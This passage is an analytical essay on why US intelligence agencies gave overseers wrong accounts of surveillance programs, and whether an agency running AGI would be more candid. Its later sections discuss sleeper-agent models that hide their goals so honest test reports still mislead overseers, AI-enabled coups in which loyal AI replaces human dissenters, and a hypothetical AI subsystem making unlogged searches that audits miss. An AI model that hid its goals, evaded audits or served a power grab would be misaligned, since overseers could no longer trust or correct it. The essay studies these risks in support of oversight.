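As far as the public knows, nobody lost a job or faced charges over any of these. The costs fell mostly on programs.

People inside the executive branch found all four errors that affected the surveillance court, but only one of the seven that affected Congress, the Supreme Court or the public. The court's judges did not find any of these errors themselves, although Judge Walton's orders in 2009 led to checks that exposed several more violations.

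This split exists partly because outsiders could not read the secret filings. But the government also had a strong reason to admit its errors to a judge who could refuse its next request. Nobody had comparable power over Clapper when he left a public answer uncorrected.

### Four causes

The need to protect a secret best explains the statements to the public. In his apology, Clapper wrote that he could "now openly correct" his answer because the government had declassified the program. Secrecy does not explain the alert list or upstream errors, because the surveillance court was entitled to hear every secret involved.

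It also explains less of what officials told the public than they suggested. Wyden (2014), in *Wyden Statement at Senate Intelligence Committee’s Open Hearing*, argued that years of misleading statements had protected no useful sources or methods and had instead hidden "bad policy choices" and violations of Americans' liberties. One of his examples was the comparison between Section 215 and grand jury subpoenas, which Justice Department officials had made more than once in testimony. He has a point, because an official who wants to protect a program can say less instead of offering a misleading comparison.

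The second cause is systems that nobody fully understood. PCLOB attributed the phone program's violations to its "technological complexity and vast scope", and that explanation fits the alert list fairly well. It fits upstream collection only in part, since the engineers must have known what their equipment captured. It hardly fits the Supreme Court case, because anyone in the National Security Division could have found out that no defendant had been sent a notice.

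Wyden and Udall (2013), in *Wyden, Udall Statement on Intelligence Officials Lack of Understanding of Bulk Collection*, wrote that if this excuse was true and "ineptitude and not malice" was to blame, people could reasonably ask whether a program that no one fully understood was an effective defense. The argument goes a little too far, because an analyst can know that a tool produces good leads without knowing how it works. But the excuse does weaken the sworn assurances that the NSA was following the rules, since those depended on somebody understanding the system.

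Private meanings for ordinary words turn up in more of the cases than any other cause:

| Word | What an outsider would take it to mean | What officials meant, or may have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Connected to a particular investigation | Needed for a method that searches everyone's records |
| Archived data | The records the NSA held | Records already in the analysts' databases |
| Communication | One email or call | Whatever the equipment captured in one piece |
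| Collect | Obtain | Obtain and then read |
| Derived from | Resulting from, directly or indirectly | Resulting from, unless an individual surveillance order came in between |
| Search | Any way of pulling up an American's messages | Entering the American's name or address, but not filtering earlier results |

Most of these meanings probably began as working jargon or as a lawyer's reading of a statute. They became a candor problem when officials used the words with outsiders who did not know the special meaning. This explanation fits the alert list poorly, because the NSA told the court that the numbers on the list met the RAS standard, and both sides understood what that meant.

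The last cause, telling too few people, explains why Congress twice renewed Section 215 uninformed and why most members did not know about the March 2026 ruling. It does not explain the errors in court filings, because those filings went directly to the judge who needed them.

*ODNI GC Bob Litt Speaking at Brookings* (Singh, 2013) reproduces a July 2013 speech in which Robert Litt, Clapper's general counsel, tried to correct public misimpressions about the programs. He said that before the votes on Section 215, every member of Congress had been able to get detailed information through briefings and written material. He was wrong about the written material for the House in 2011, because the House committee had not shared the updated paper with other members. Litt may not have known that, in which case he too was relying on somebody else's account.

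Claims about what the programs achieved do not fit any of the four causes well. Wyden said in July 2013 that he and Udall had spent much of 2011 asking for evidence that bulk internet records were as valuable as the briefing papers claimed. The agencies could not produce any, and the program closed. He added that officials had also misled the surveillance court about the program's value, in statements that were still classified. Judging whether a program yields useful intelligence is an intelligence agency's ordinary work, so complexity is a poor excuse. A more likely explanation is that the people best placed to judge the program also wanted to keep it.

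### Error or deception

The view that the agencies mostly erred and reported themselves relies heavily on PCLOB, which could read classified files. Besides the board's finding on the phone records program, its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) found "no evidence of intentional abuse" and attributed many of the violations to technical complexity. The board reached the same conclusion about the narrower phone records system that followed, and wrote that NSA staff had "worked diligently to diagnose, report, and repair" its problems. In April 2026 the board's staff reported that the agencies' rate of compliance with the rules on choosing targets was still high (PCLOB).

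In his Brookings speech, Litt said that the agencies must report every compliance matter to the court, "large or small". The phone records program after 2009 supports this. According to PCLOB, the government reported ten types of violation between late 2009 and late 2013. Eight were isolated, and some were trivial. One analyst mistyped an email address and sent information to the wrong person. Another time, the government filed a compliance report on a Monday when it was due the previous Friday.

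An agency that admits it reported a violation late is probably taking its duty to the court seriously. Yet for the first year and a half of that period, the same court was still approving upstream collection based on a false description of the program. Staff can report a violation only if they recognize it as one. If they understand a rule or program differently from the judge, they may report every violation they notice and still leave the judge badly misinformed.

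Litt also argued that unintentional errors are less likely to go unnoticed when more people from more organizations are checking. That is true if the checkers work independently, but the inspector general's office missed the alert list error partly because it relied on the directorate it was checking.

Wyden and the civil liberties groups see a pattern in the same record. He told the Senate committee in January 2014 that a "culture of misinformation" would not be easy to fix, though he called the agencies' staff overwhelmingly dedicated and blamed senior officials. The Brennan Center calls the FBI's filter an evasion of the rules Congress had just passed. Critics also question how much PCLOB's findings cover. emptywheel's *PCLOB Ignores Glaring Section 702 Non-Compliance* points out that prosecutors had for years ignored the duty to notify defendants, yet the board's 2014 report, which described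 that duty, found PRISM in compliance with the statute's structural requirements.

The critics' best argument is that the errors kept helping the agencies. All six of the private meanings above let an agency do more, or admit less, than the ordinary meaning would have. If honest misunderstandings were equally likely to help or hurt an agency, all six would help it only one time in 64.

But the calculation wrongly assumes that people notice both kinds of error equally often. When an agency reads a rule too strictly, it gives up something it was allowed to do, so there is no violation to report and no story for a newspaper. At least one mistake, the wrong totals for the alert list, didn't benefit the NSA and looks like carelessness.

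Errors can also consistently favor a program when everyone involved believes what they write. Staff who want to keep a program have little reason to question a description that satisfies the judge, and good reason to recheck one that might get the program shut down. This probably explains the errors in the filings to the surveillance court better than deceit or bad luck. It does not excuse Clapper's office, which knew the answer was wrong and left it uncorrected.

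### Evidence that would separate the readings

Internal messages from the time would be the best evidence of intent. The NSA lawyer's 2006 email asking colleagues to check his draft is good evidence that he meant to be accurate. The public has nothing similar for the upstream filings or for the National Security Division's review of Verrilli's brief. A message in which someone noticed the discrepancy and advised silence would be strong evidence that the critics are right.

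The cases also differ in how long officials took to report an error after discovering it. Justice Department lawyers reported the alert list problem after six days and the upstream collection problem after eleven. In 2016, officials attended a hearing without reporting the error, then waited another 20 days. The first two delays are short, but they are counted from when the lawyers understood the problem, and NSA staff had known the underlying facts for years by then.

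Honest mistakes should also become rarer after somebody explains them. The FBI's filter was based on the same reasoning as the NSA's alert list, but a different agency made the mistake more than fifteen years later, so the repetition may show only that nobody passed on the lesson. It is more troubling that the FBI kept using filters after it turned off the first one, though the Justice Department had apparently approved the second.

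In *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA*, Wyden (2026) told the Senate in April 2026 that earlier governments would have worked with the court to fix such problems, while this one was appealing to avoid ever fixing them. An appeal is a weak sign of bad faith because it puts the disagreement before another judge, and keeping the ruling from the public past the legal deadline is a stronger sign.

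### Cases nobody found

All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody discovered. An agency that reported every honest mistake and hid every lie would have a known record made up entirely of honest mistakes, and so would an agency that never lied. A long list of self-reported errors is therefore not enough to distinguish between the two.

No one can work out how many failures remain hidden, because no one knows what share of them overseers, reporters and leakers find. The eleven known cases imply a total of about twelve if they find nine in ten, and 44 if they find one in four. The surveillance court also has no role in much of the NSA's collection abroad, so errors there would not have shown up in its opinions.

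Sometimes people discover a failure but cannot measure it. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the number of searches for Americans made with the FBI's filter, and the share of them that broke the rules, "remain unknown".

Hidden cases have turned up before. In August 2013, after the government confirmed that the NSA had broken privacy rules thousands of times a year, *Wyden, Udall Statement on Reports of Compliance Violations* called this "just the tip of a larger iceberg". When the government released the papers on the phone records violations, *Wyden and Udall Statement on the Declassification of FISA Court Opinions* said the public could now see something of the iceberg's size and shape, but that significant information about the email records program was still classified. The warning had been accurate, so the public record that August understated the problem. But the surveillance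 court already knew about the phone records violations, because it had dealt with them in 2009.

### What the leaks told the overseers

Leaks are a useful check because an agency does not choose what they contain. If the NSA had been hiding the phone records program or Section 702 collection from its closed-door overseers, Snowden's files had a good chance of exposing it. But the court and the intelligence committees knew about both programs, and about the serious violations of 2009 and 2011. This is the best support for Litt's claim in his Brookings speech that "all three branches of Government knew about these programs", though it is limited because the leaked files seldom recorded what officials had said to a judge.

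Litt's claim also uses the word "branches" loosely, since it here meant one secret court and, in Congress, mainly four committees. Other legislators, ordinary judges and the public learned of the phone records program itself from the leaks. Congress had extended Section 215 twice while the committees knew about bulk collection, and it banned the practice two years after the leaks.

Steven Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2016, called the changes in surveillance policy after the leaks "a tacit admission" that oversight behind closed doors had failed. Public anger was not the only reason to change course, because PCLOB and a federal appeals court also rejected the phone records program once they examined it. Aftergood criticized the House Intelligence Committee for ignoring its own part in the affair in its report on Snowden. Barton Gellman, who had covered the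 leaks for the *Washington Post*, found several apparent errors in the report, which suggests that overseers who keep secrets can also misinform the public.

### The CIA's interrogation program

The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into how the CIA interrogated terrorism suspects between 2002 and 2008 helps show whether these problems were limited to surveillance. Committee Democrats worked on it for six years and released a 499-page summary in December 2014. The summary concluded that the CIA had routinely given "extensive inaccurate information" to Congress and the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014). MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) adds that the CIA also misinformed the Justice Department and its own inspector general. The CIA had misrepresented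 the methods it used in its secret prisons and overstated what they achieved.

The CIA acknowledged that some of its claims had been inaccurate or imprecise, but denied that it had "systematically and intentionally misled" anyone. It maintained that it had portrayed the program's overall nature and value accurately, and that the program had helped thwart attacks. The committee's Republicans agreed with the agency and accused the Democrats of a flawed and biased review, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). CIA Director John Brennan also disputed the committee's account of how the agency had briefed Congress. But the committee said an internal CIA review had found "numerous inaccuracies" in the agency's claims of effectiveness, according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report*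 (2014). Both sides therefore accepted that overseers had received wrong information, but they disagreed about how much and whether it was intentional, as in the dispute over the NSA.

The causes differed from those in the surveillance cases, however. A computer system that no single person understands cannot explain inaccurate reports about interrogations, nor can secrecy from the public explain those given to the CIA's own inspector general. The cases are most alike in their exaggeration of results. *Torture Report Finally Released*, by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the committee used the CIA's own papers to show that the agency's 20 most frequent claims of plots stopped by the interrogations were "wrong in fundamental respects".

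The committee's staff found this error by comparing more than 6.3 million pages of CIA documents with what the agency had said. None of the eleven surveillance cases was discovered this way. No overseer has checked the NSA's filings to the surveillance court on that scale, so the view that the NSA made its errors in good faith has been tested less rigorously.

The comparison is limited because one party's staff wrote the report and the program was notorious. CIA officers whose methods many people considered torture also had more to fear from an accurate account than NSA analysts did. The National Security Archive says that several CIA officers protested against the program or refused to take part, and that the agency's directors overruled the criticism and misled Congress. The nearest known equivalent in the alert list case is the NSA inspector general's 2006 suggestion to spell out the alert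 process in the court's order, but that was advice about drafting and nobody seems to have pressed it.

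## Would agencies controlling AGI tell overseers the truth

Some people who expect AGI soon also expect the US government to control it, and they count on existing checks to keep the government honest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for this view in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government could do this without nationalizing the AI companies. They might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site.

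Aschenbrenner thought AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and that this would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command it. He saw only "one chain of command and set of institutions that has proven itself", the government's. Courts, laws and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders had restrained the government for centuries, he wrote, while the AI labs' own governance arrangements had "collapsed the first time they were tested".

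In a footnote, he added that Congress and even the Vice President had not known about the Manhattan Project. "We probably shouldn't repeat that here," he wrote, suggesting that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) says there was "minimal notification to Congress", not none, but lists this among the practices that became a template for later secret programs. The footnote weakens his argument, because Congress could check almost nothing in the closest precedent for his project. The Senate had also confirmed James Clapper, so confirmation would not guarantee candor.

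Aschenbrenner was comparing the government with private companies, and agency failings do not show that companies would be more candid.

### The government and AI companies in 2026

Private companies still build the most capable models. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the digital rights group EFF, told a House subcommittee in June that five US companies were generally considered to be at the frontier. People still argue over whether the state should have a larger role. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argued in September that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. In November, Ackerman (2026), writing from the political left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called for nationalizing the AI companies.

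The government has so far bought access to AI models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center in Just Security, describes the deals and the Pentagon's dispute with a ninth company, Anthropic.

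Anthropic's model Claude was running on classified military systems under a contract that prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defense contracts, and Anthropic sued. The company won a preliminary injunction, according to Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, but parts of the NSA still lost access to one of its models in June (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

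Much of the dispute was about data the government can buy. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026) quotes press reports that the Pentagon wanted to analyze commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic objected but was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the surveillance laws, which includes Americans' messages with foreign targets.

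In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all AI models. The NSA also has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing new models, but Kosiba did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September the agency's cybersecurity chief said AI would do "much faster" what now takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

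The public knows much less about what language models do with data collected under Section 702. The best evidence comes from surveillance court opinions discussed in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*. In 2023 the court approved NSA procedures that exclude automated "processing" from the rules on searches. It also approved a classified NSA system that automatically sorts collected data into smaller sets and, in 2024, a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive. The note infers that these tools resemble search engines that use language models to match documents by meaning, not only by keyword. That is plausible, but the published opinions leave out the technical details.

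The rules for such systems are also changing. A 2024 memorandum by President Biden required agencies to make yearly inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety. President Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026. The replacement he issued requires AI use to respect civil liberties but leaves the details to a policy framework due in September.

### The argument from surveillance to AGI

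The case for expecting less than full candor from an agency that controls AGI has three premises:

1. Overseers received wrong or incomplete accounts of surveillance programs because of secrecy, systems nobody fully understood, private meanings for ordinary words, and the small number of people told.
2. Each of these causes would be at least as strong in an agency running AGI.
3. Nothing about AGI would make errors so much easier to catch that it offset those causes.

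If all three premises are true, overseers should expect to get wrong accounts of AGI at least as often as they did of surveillance. The earlier cases support the first premise well, but the second depends on which cause one considers.

Secrecy would almost certainly increase. Aschenbrenner wanted AGI researchers to work under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, because a foreign spy who copied a finished model would have the whole weapon. That is a serious reason for secrecy. Guariglia warned that government secrets and companies' trade secrets could together prevent outsiders from examining a system's training data or uses. But in the surveillance cases, secrecy mainly explained what officials told the public. It gives much less reason to expect that officials would make false statements to judges and legislators with clearances.

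Complexity would be a more serious problem for those overseers. Law professor Ashley Deeks calls the problem a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name, and summarizes it in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is the secrecy that stops outsiders from seeing what an agency does. The inner box is AI whose workings the agency cannot explain, so "even those making the national security decisions cannot fully understand how they are made". Her argument does not assume that officials are dishonest or incompetent.

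The NSA could at least diagram its phone records system in 2009 and check each component against the rules. Nobody can do the same for the inside of a language model, which consists of billions of numbers, most of which have no separate meaning that an engineer could check against a rule. The *Texas Law Review* note says the "black box" label is exaggerated but accepts that people often cannot explain why a model made a particular decision.

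Overseers can learn much of what they need to know without anyone understanding how the model works. For example, whether a model can open a certain database depends on its access permissions, which engineers can check. How hard the model is to understand is therefore a poor excuse for a false statement about what data a system can reach, but a better one for failing to predict what the system will do with that data.

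Patel (2025) argues in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Deeks warns that companies "could be careless or untruthful" about that data. Patel adds that members of Congress may not know whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, and so may not know which mistakes to investigate.

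Officials have already used words with private meanings. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the contracts needed no extra limits because the law already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Patel replied that this is true only if "surveillance" excludes both the records that agencies buy and the Americans' messages that foreign intelligence programs pick up. The purchases can be large. In 2020 reporters found that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. A legislator who is told that the military does no mass domestic surveillance would probably not guess that "surveillance" excludes such purchases.

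OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has similar problems. *Claude and the Constitution* quotes wording that bars the AI from being "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans or used for "unconstrained" monitoring of their private information. "Intentionally" leaves room for a defense like Clapper's "not wittingly", and "unconstrained" doesn't specify what constraint would be enough. In early March, Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that the deal did not explicitly prohibit using purchased data. The wording quoted in *Claude and the Constitution* does prohibit deliberately tracking Americans with such data. But according to Tech Policy Press, the contract does not cover the NSA.

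In 2023, however, the NSA wrote its special meaning of "processing" into its procedures and asked the court to approve it first. A special meaning does much less harm when the judge knows about it than when it is kept private, as in 2006, when NSA staff decided for themselves that an automated comparison did not count as access to the phone records and the court found out more than two years later.

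The number of people told is the hardest cause to predict. Congress would have to pay for an AGI project, and Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, so it would almost certainly know the project existed. But members who read the 2009 briefing paper knew that bulk collection existed and still did not learn how far a single search reached. Members of Congress have few staff with clearances, and fewer would know how to question an AI engineer. Fear of spies would also give officials a reason to brief only a few leaders.

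The second premise therefore holds up well for complexity and private meanings, but less well for the number of people told. Complexity and private meanings mostly produced errors that officials may have believed, so the surveillance record gives more reason to expect honest but wrong reports about AGI than lies.

### An assurance about Americans' data

Suppose an agency gives its analysts an AI assistant that reads messages collected from foreign targets. Testers try thousands of requests that name Americans, and the assistant rejects every one that lacks a recorded reason and a supervisor's approval. The agency then tells the surveillance court that its AI never searches Americans' data.

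The assistant also has a subsystem that updates the files on foreign targets. One night it processes new messages in which a target writes repeatedly to a man in Ohio. To identify him, it retrieves his messages with other targets, then raises the first target's priority score. In the morning an analyst sees the new score but none of the Ohio man's messages.

The engineers might sincerely call this "processing", because a machine started it and it helped organize information. But under the NSA definition the court approved in 2023, an action is not processing if it makes "affirmative use" of information for intelligence analysis, even when no person looks at the information. The court gave the example of software that adds an American to a no-fly list with no human involved. Raising a score after reading the man's messages would probably count as affirmative use too, which would make it a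 search that nobody had justified and make the agency's report false.

Everyone involved could have been honest. The testers described the assistant correctly, and the official who signed the report relied on them, much as an NSA lawyer relied on a reviewer in 2006. A candid report would have stated that the assistant passed its tests and that nobody had tested the subsystem. The judge would have been less reassured but would have known what to ask about.

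An audit might not find the error. Suppose the subsystem makes a million retrievals a night, and one in 10,000 is an improper search for an American. That is 100 improper searches a night, or 36,500 a year. An auditor who checks 1,000 retrievals at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding none. The auditor would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

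A computer could check all million retrievals, but only if the log recorded whom each one concerned and whether that person was American. The subsystem may not have that information. Patel cites studies in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to people's public LinkedIn profiles, using what the people had written. A system with that ability can find an American without anyone entering a name, so a check for names would miss the retrieval.

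Official counts of searches could also mislead. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission to search location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. That figure was useful when each search looked for something specific, but if an analyst asked a model to look through the whole dataset for suspicious patterns, the count would rise by only one.

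Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, fears that analysts could avoid the rules altogether by typing a prompt, because nobody would have to log or justify the prompt. The group is probably wrong about what the law allows, since the court's reasoning treats any retrieval of messages for a person to read as a search. But it has good grounds to worry about what agencies will do, because the FBI's filter already let staff retrieve Americans' messages without recording a reason.

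### Why AGI might be easier to oversee

AGI would get far more attention than the phone records did. Before Snowden, hardly anyone outside the government knew to ask about bulk collection. In spring 2026, before any comparable leak, *Claude and the Constitution* listed dozens of questions for Congress to ask officials, including whether the surveillance court had received a full description of every AI system used with Section 702. The public also knows about the Pentagon's demands largely because Anthropic objected to them openly. Companies that supply an AGI project could give overseers a source of information they lacked in 2006.

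But attention helps only if overseers can act on it. The senators who questioned Clapper already knew about the phone records, yet the public got no correction for three months. In a review of Deeks's book, Patel notes that Congress may have little interest in close oversight while both parties regard AI as the key to competing with China.

Overseers can also test an AI system in ways they cannot test an official. They can repeat a request a thousand times, change one detail and compare the results, and require the system to record every file it opens. If such records had existed and someone had read them, the alert list might have lasted days instead of years. But agencies do not always keep such records. The NSA, for example, did not have to record its searches of the "corporate store" of phone record results.

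Test results can also be wrong. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. If an agency's model hid its goals this way, the agency could report its test results truthfully and still mislead its overseers.

The agencies' record of reporting their own errors to the surveillance court is another reason for some optimism. An agency with AGI might continue to do this, and could even use AI to find its violations sooner. But the agencies were reporting to a court that could refuse the government's next request. No court has to approve an AGI project every year, and the surveillance court would see only the parts that involved surveillance. The agencies' reports to Congress may be a better guide to how they would report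 on the rest, and errors in those reports more often went uncorrected.

An AGI project might also have a different culture from the NSA's. In Aschenbrenner's joint venture, many staff would come from AI companies and might be less used to secrecy and quicker to object. The eleven surveillance cases cannot show how such people would behave.

### Why AGI might be harder to oversee

A secret program needs many workers, and some will notice that something is wrong and tell somebody. People uncovered every one of the surveillance errors, from the government lawyers who asked about the alert list to Snowden, who copied files. The Manhattan Project, despite its secrecy, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations.

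AGI could remove most of those workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey, and that advanced AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. They are writing about coups, in which AI might develop weapons without human workers who could expose the plan. The same change would affect candor, because an agency would not have to silence an analyst who objected if software did the analyst's job.

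Aschenbrenner raised this danger, but only about companies. In another footnote, he wrote that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. He also imagined a government project running a hundred million AGIs. His argument relied on people in government refusing illegal orders, but automation could remove those people from an agency just as it could remove dissenters from a company.

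The loss of dissenters is not inevitable, because developers could train AI to refuse unlawful instructions or to report violations to an inspector general. Davidson and his colleagues do not expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, because people will press for military and government systems to follow the law. But in one of their scenarios, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. An AI that must report violations raises the same problem, since the agency would probably control its instructions and the channel for its reports.

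The NSA says it will keep people in charge. Kosiba said that AI's output will always require a human to "double-, triple-check" that the agency is obeying the law, according to ExecutiveGov. He also said that AI would help analysts but not replace them, because "that creative thought process cannot be replaced by a model" (GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*). This second claim may be true of the NSA in 2026, but it cannot be true of AGI, which by definition could do nearly all of an analyst's thinking. Checking everything would also take up much of the time the NSA wants AI to save, and Guariglia warned that staff short of time tend to approve a system's conclusions without verifying them.

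Rapid AI progress could also make an accurate description of a system wrong between the time an official signed it and the time a judge read it. The false description of the alert list stood for about 29 months, and after its discovery the NSA needed more than five months to finish reviewing the system. Aschenbrenner expected automated research to make a decade's progress in a year. At that rate, 29 months would bring about 24 years of progress, and the agency might replace a system before finishing a five-month review of it.

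Officials would also have stronger arguments for continuing a program despite violations. In 2009 Judge Walton let the phone records program continue because the government called it vital, though PCLOB later found little evidence that it was. An agency running AGI could tell a judge that even a month's pause would let China take the lead. That might be true, and Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could decide a war. The judge would be even less able to check the claim than Walton was, and would have more reason to fear being wrong.

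## Proposed safeguards tested against the cases

Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to keep the people running a secret AI program honest. Four of the surveillance cases are a good test of these proposals because each failed in a different way: the false description of the alert list, the bundles in upstream collection, Clapper's uncorrected answer, and the assurance to the Supreme Court about notice to defendants.

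These cases are a fairly easy test, because people can design safeguards with known failures in mind. Even so, no single proposal would have caught all four failures.

| Safeguard | Alert list | Upstream bundles | Clapper's answer | Notice assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to congressional committees | No | No | No | No |
| A technical board with a veto | Only if it checked surveillance rules | Only if it checked surveillance rules | No | No |
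| A dissent channel that must reach a decision | Perhaps | Unlikely | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Overseers' own access to data and logs | Very likely | Very likely | No | No |

### Duties to report to Congress

Ashley Deeks, who described the "double black box", wants Congress to regulate the most dangerous AI as it regulates covert action. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) proposes a framework statute requiring the president to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool. The document would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that its use was lawful and worth the risk. The president would notify certain committees soon afterwards and keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and changes. Deeks wrote in Just Security that if Congress can't agree on such a law, she would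 settle for a simpler duty to report on national security AI. She also suggested a joint committee on AI with a permanent expert staff.

Deeks expects lawyers from several agencies to review each determination before anything reaches Congress, as they do for covert action. Such a group might have noticed in 2006 that the government's legal memorandum on phone records left out the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

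This safeguard would probably not have exposed the alert list problem. The NSA staff who misdescribed the list to a judge would have given the president and the committees the same description. The president already had the same duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, and officials cannot report a failure that nobody has recognized. The same is true of upstream collection.

Deeks's definition of high risk might also have excluded the phone records program. The definition covers tools that could cost lives, or that could seriously damage diplomatic or military relations if exposed. Her examples include AI that leads directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, but harm to Americans' privacy alone does not make a tool high risk. She notes that Congress could lengthen the list.

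Patel thinks the reporting duties Deeks proposes would improve on current practice, but doubts that the model fits AI. Laws on covert action and war powers depend on the president doing something identifiable, such as sending troops, and then telling Congress. An AI system may run in the background all day, so Congress would first have to decide which of the system's decisions or errors deserved a notice. The alert list, though much simpler than AI, supports her objection. It compared phone numbers every day for more than two years, and no single day's comparison stood out as an event to report.

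Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the information if they got it, and whether they would need case studies or simulations to understand a system. A joint committee with its own experts would partly address this. Its staff could ask better questions than most members, but those questions would still be about the agency's own description of the system.

Congress is already considering a bill that would require the DNI to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes this requirement, which is in section 705. Each notice would cover the risks, advantages, planned safeguards and future testing, according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark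 Kelly's office. The Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May.

Reporting before deployment is better than reporting afterwards, but how well it works depends a lot on what counts as novel. The NSA had used an alert list before the surveillance court approved the phone records program, so in May 2006 it could have called the list an existing tool. It was also collecting bundles of messages before the court first approved Section 702 collection.

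The Senate bill would also require the agencies to track AI "incidents." The text Congress published defines these as compromises to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which describes a hacked or broken system. An AI that worked as designed while searching for Americans without a recorded reason would probably not count. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Somebody would first have to recognize the incident and report it.

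### A board with a veto

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed safeguards for an AGI project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether the government should have one. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous ability.

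The scheduled reports would not have exposed the alert list, because the NSA reported regularly to the surveillance court and repeated the false description each time. The other triggers show what a model can do better than they show whether its operators are following the rules.

The board she proposes is a stronger check. Congress would give a group of civilian technical experts the power to stop the project from training a larger model or putting a model to a new internal use. Before each major step, the technical team would have to get a supermajority of the board to accept a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe. Giving a model access to more data could be one of those steps.

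The surveillance court also had a veto, but it had no technical experts and no way to inspect the NSA's systems. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centers, information and personnel as contractors working on site. A board member could have asked to see the alert list and its approval records. But Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, so checking a phone database against a court order might not be its job unless that task were added.

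Her reports would go to the board, selected executive branch officials, and the project's own auditors and risk monitors. She does not list Congress as a direct recipient, though inspectors general might report to it. The project could therefore be completely candid with its board while most legislators knew as little about it as they did about Section 215 in 2010.

The board would also need protection from the president. Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can come from one party. PCLOB has the same party limit, but it did not protect members from removal in 2025. A president would have more reason to remove members who could halt an AGI project than members who could only publish reports.

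O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would give Congress itself the veto. A statute would bar agencies from using advanced AI for certain sensitive purposes, perhaps including criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, until Congress passed a law approving the particular system. Agencies would submit a technical description, test results and proposed safeguards. Congress could set an expiry date for its approval and make the approval void if an agency broke the conditions.

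This would give Congress some of the leverage that Judge Bates had in 2011. It would also stop officials from basing a program like bulk collection on an unexpected reading of an old law. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and may not handle technical questions well. When a system is classified, most members might again have to vote on something they could read about only in a locked room.

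### A dissent channel

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to have a way to object that forces a decision. Some agencies' dissent channels only inform leaders that somebody disagrees. She prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel, ideally including relevant experts from outside the objector's chain of command, examines a technical objection. In an AGI project, the panel could draw on the project's internal auditors. The objector could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case.

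A panel to hear disputes might have caught the alert list problem before the court approved the program. If the NSA inspector general's office had taken its April 2006 suggestion about the court order to such a panel, somebody would have had to decide whether the judge needed to know about the alert process. But the office apparently did not see the matter as a dispute, so it might never have gone to the panel.

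A dissent channel helps only people who can see that something is wrong. The upstream engineers may not have known what the court believed, so they were even less likely to object.

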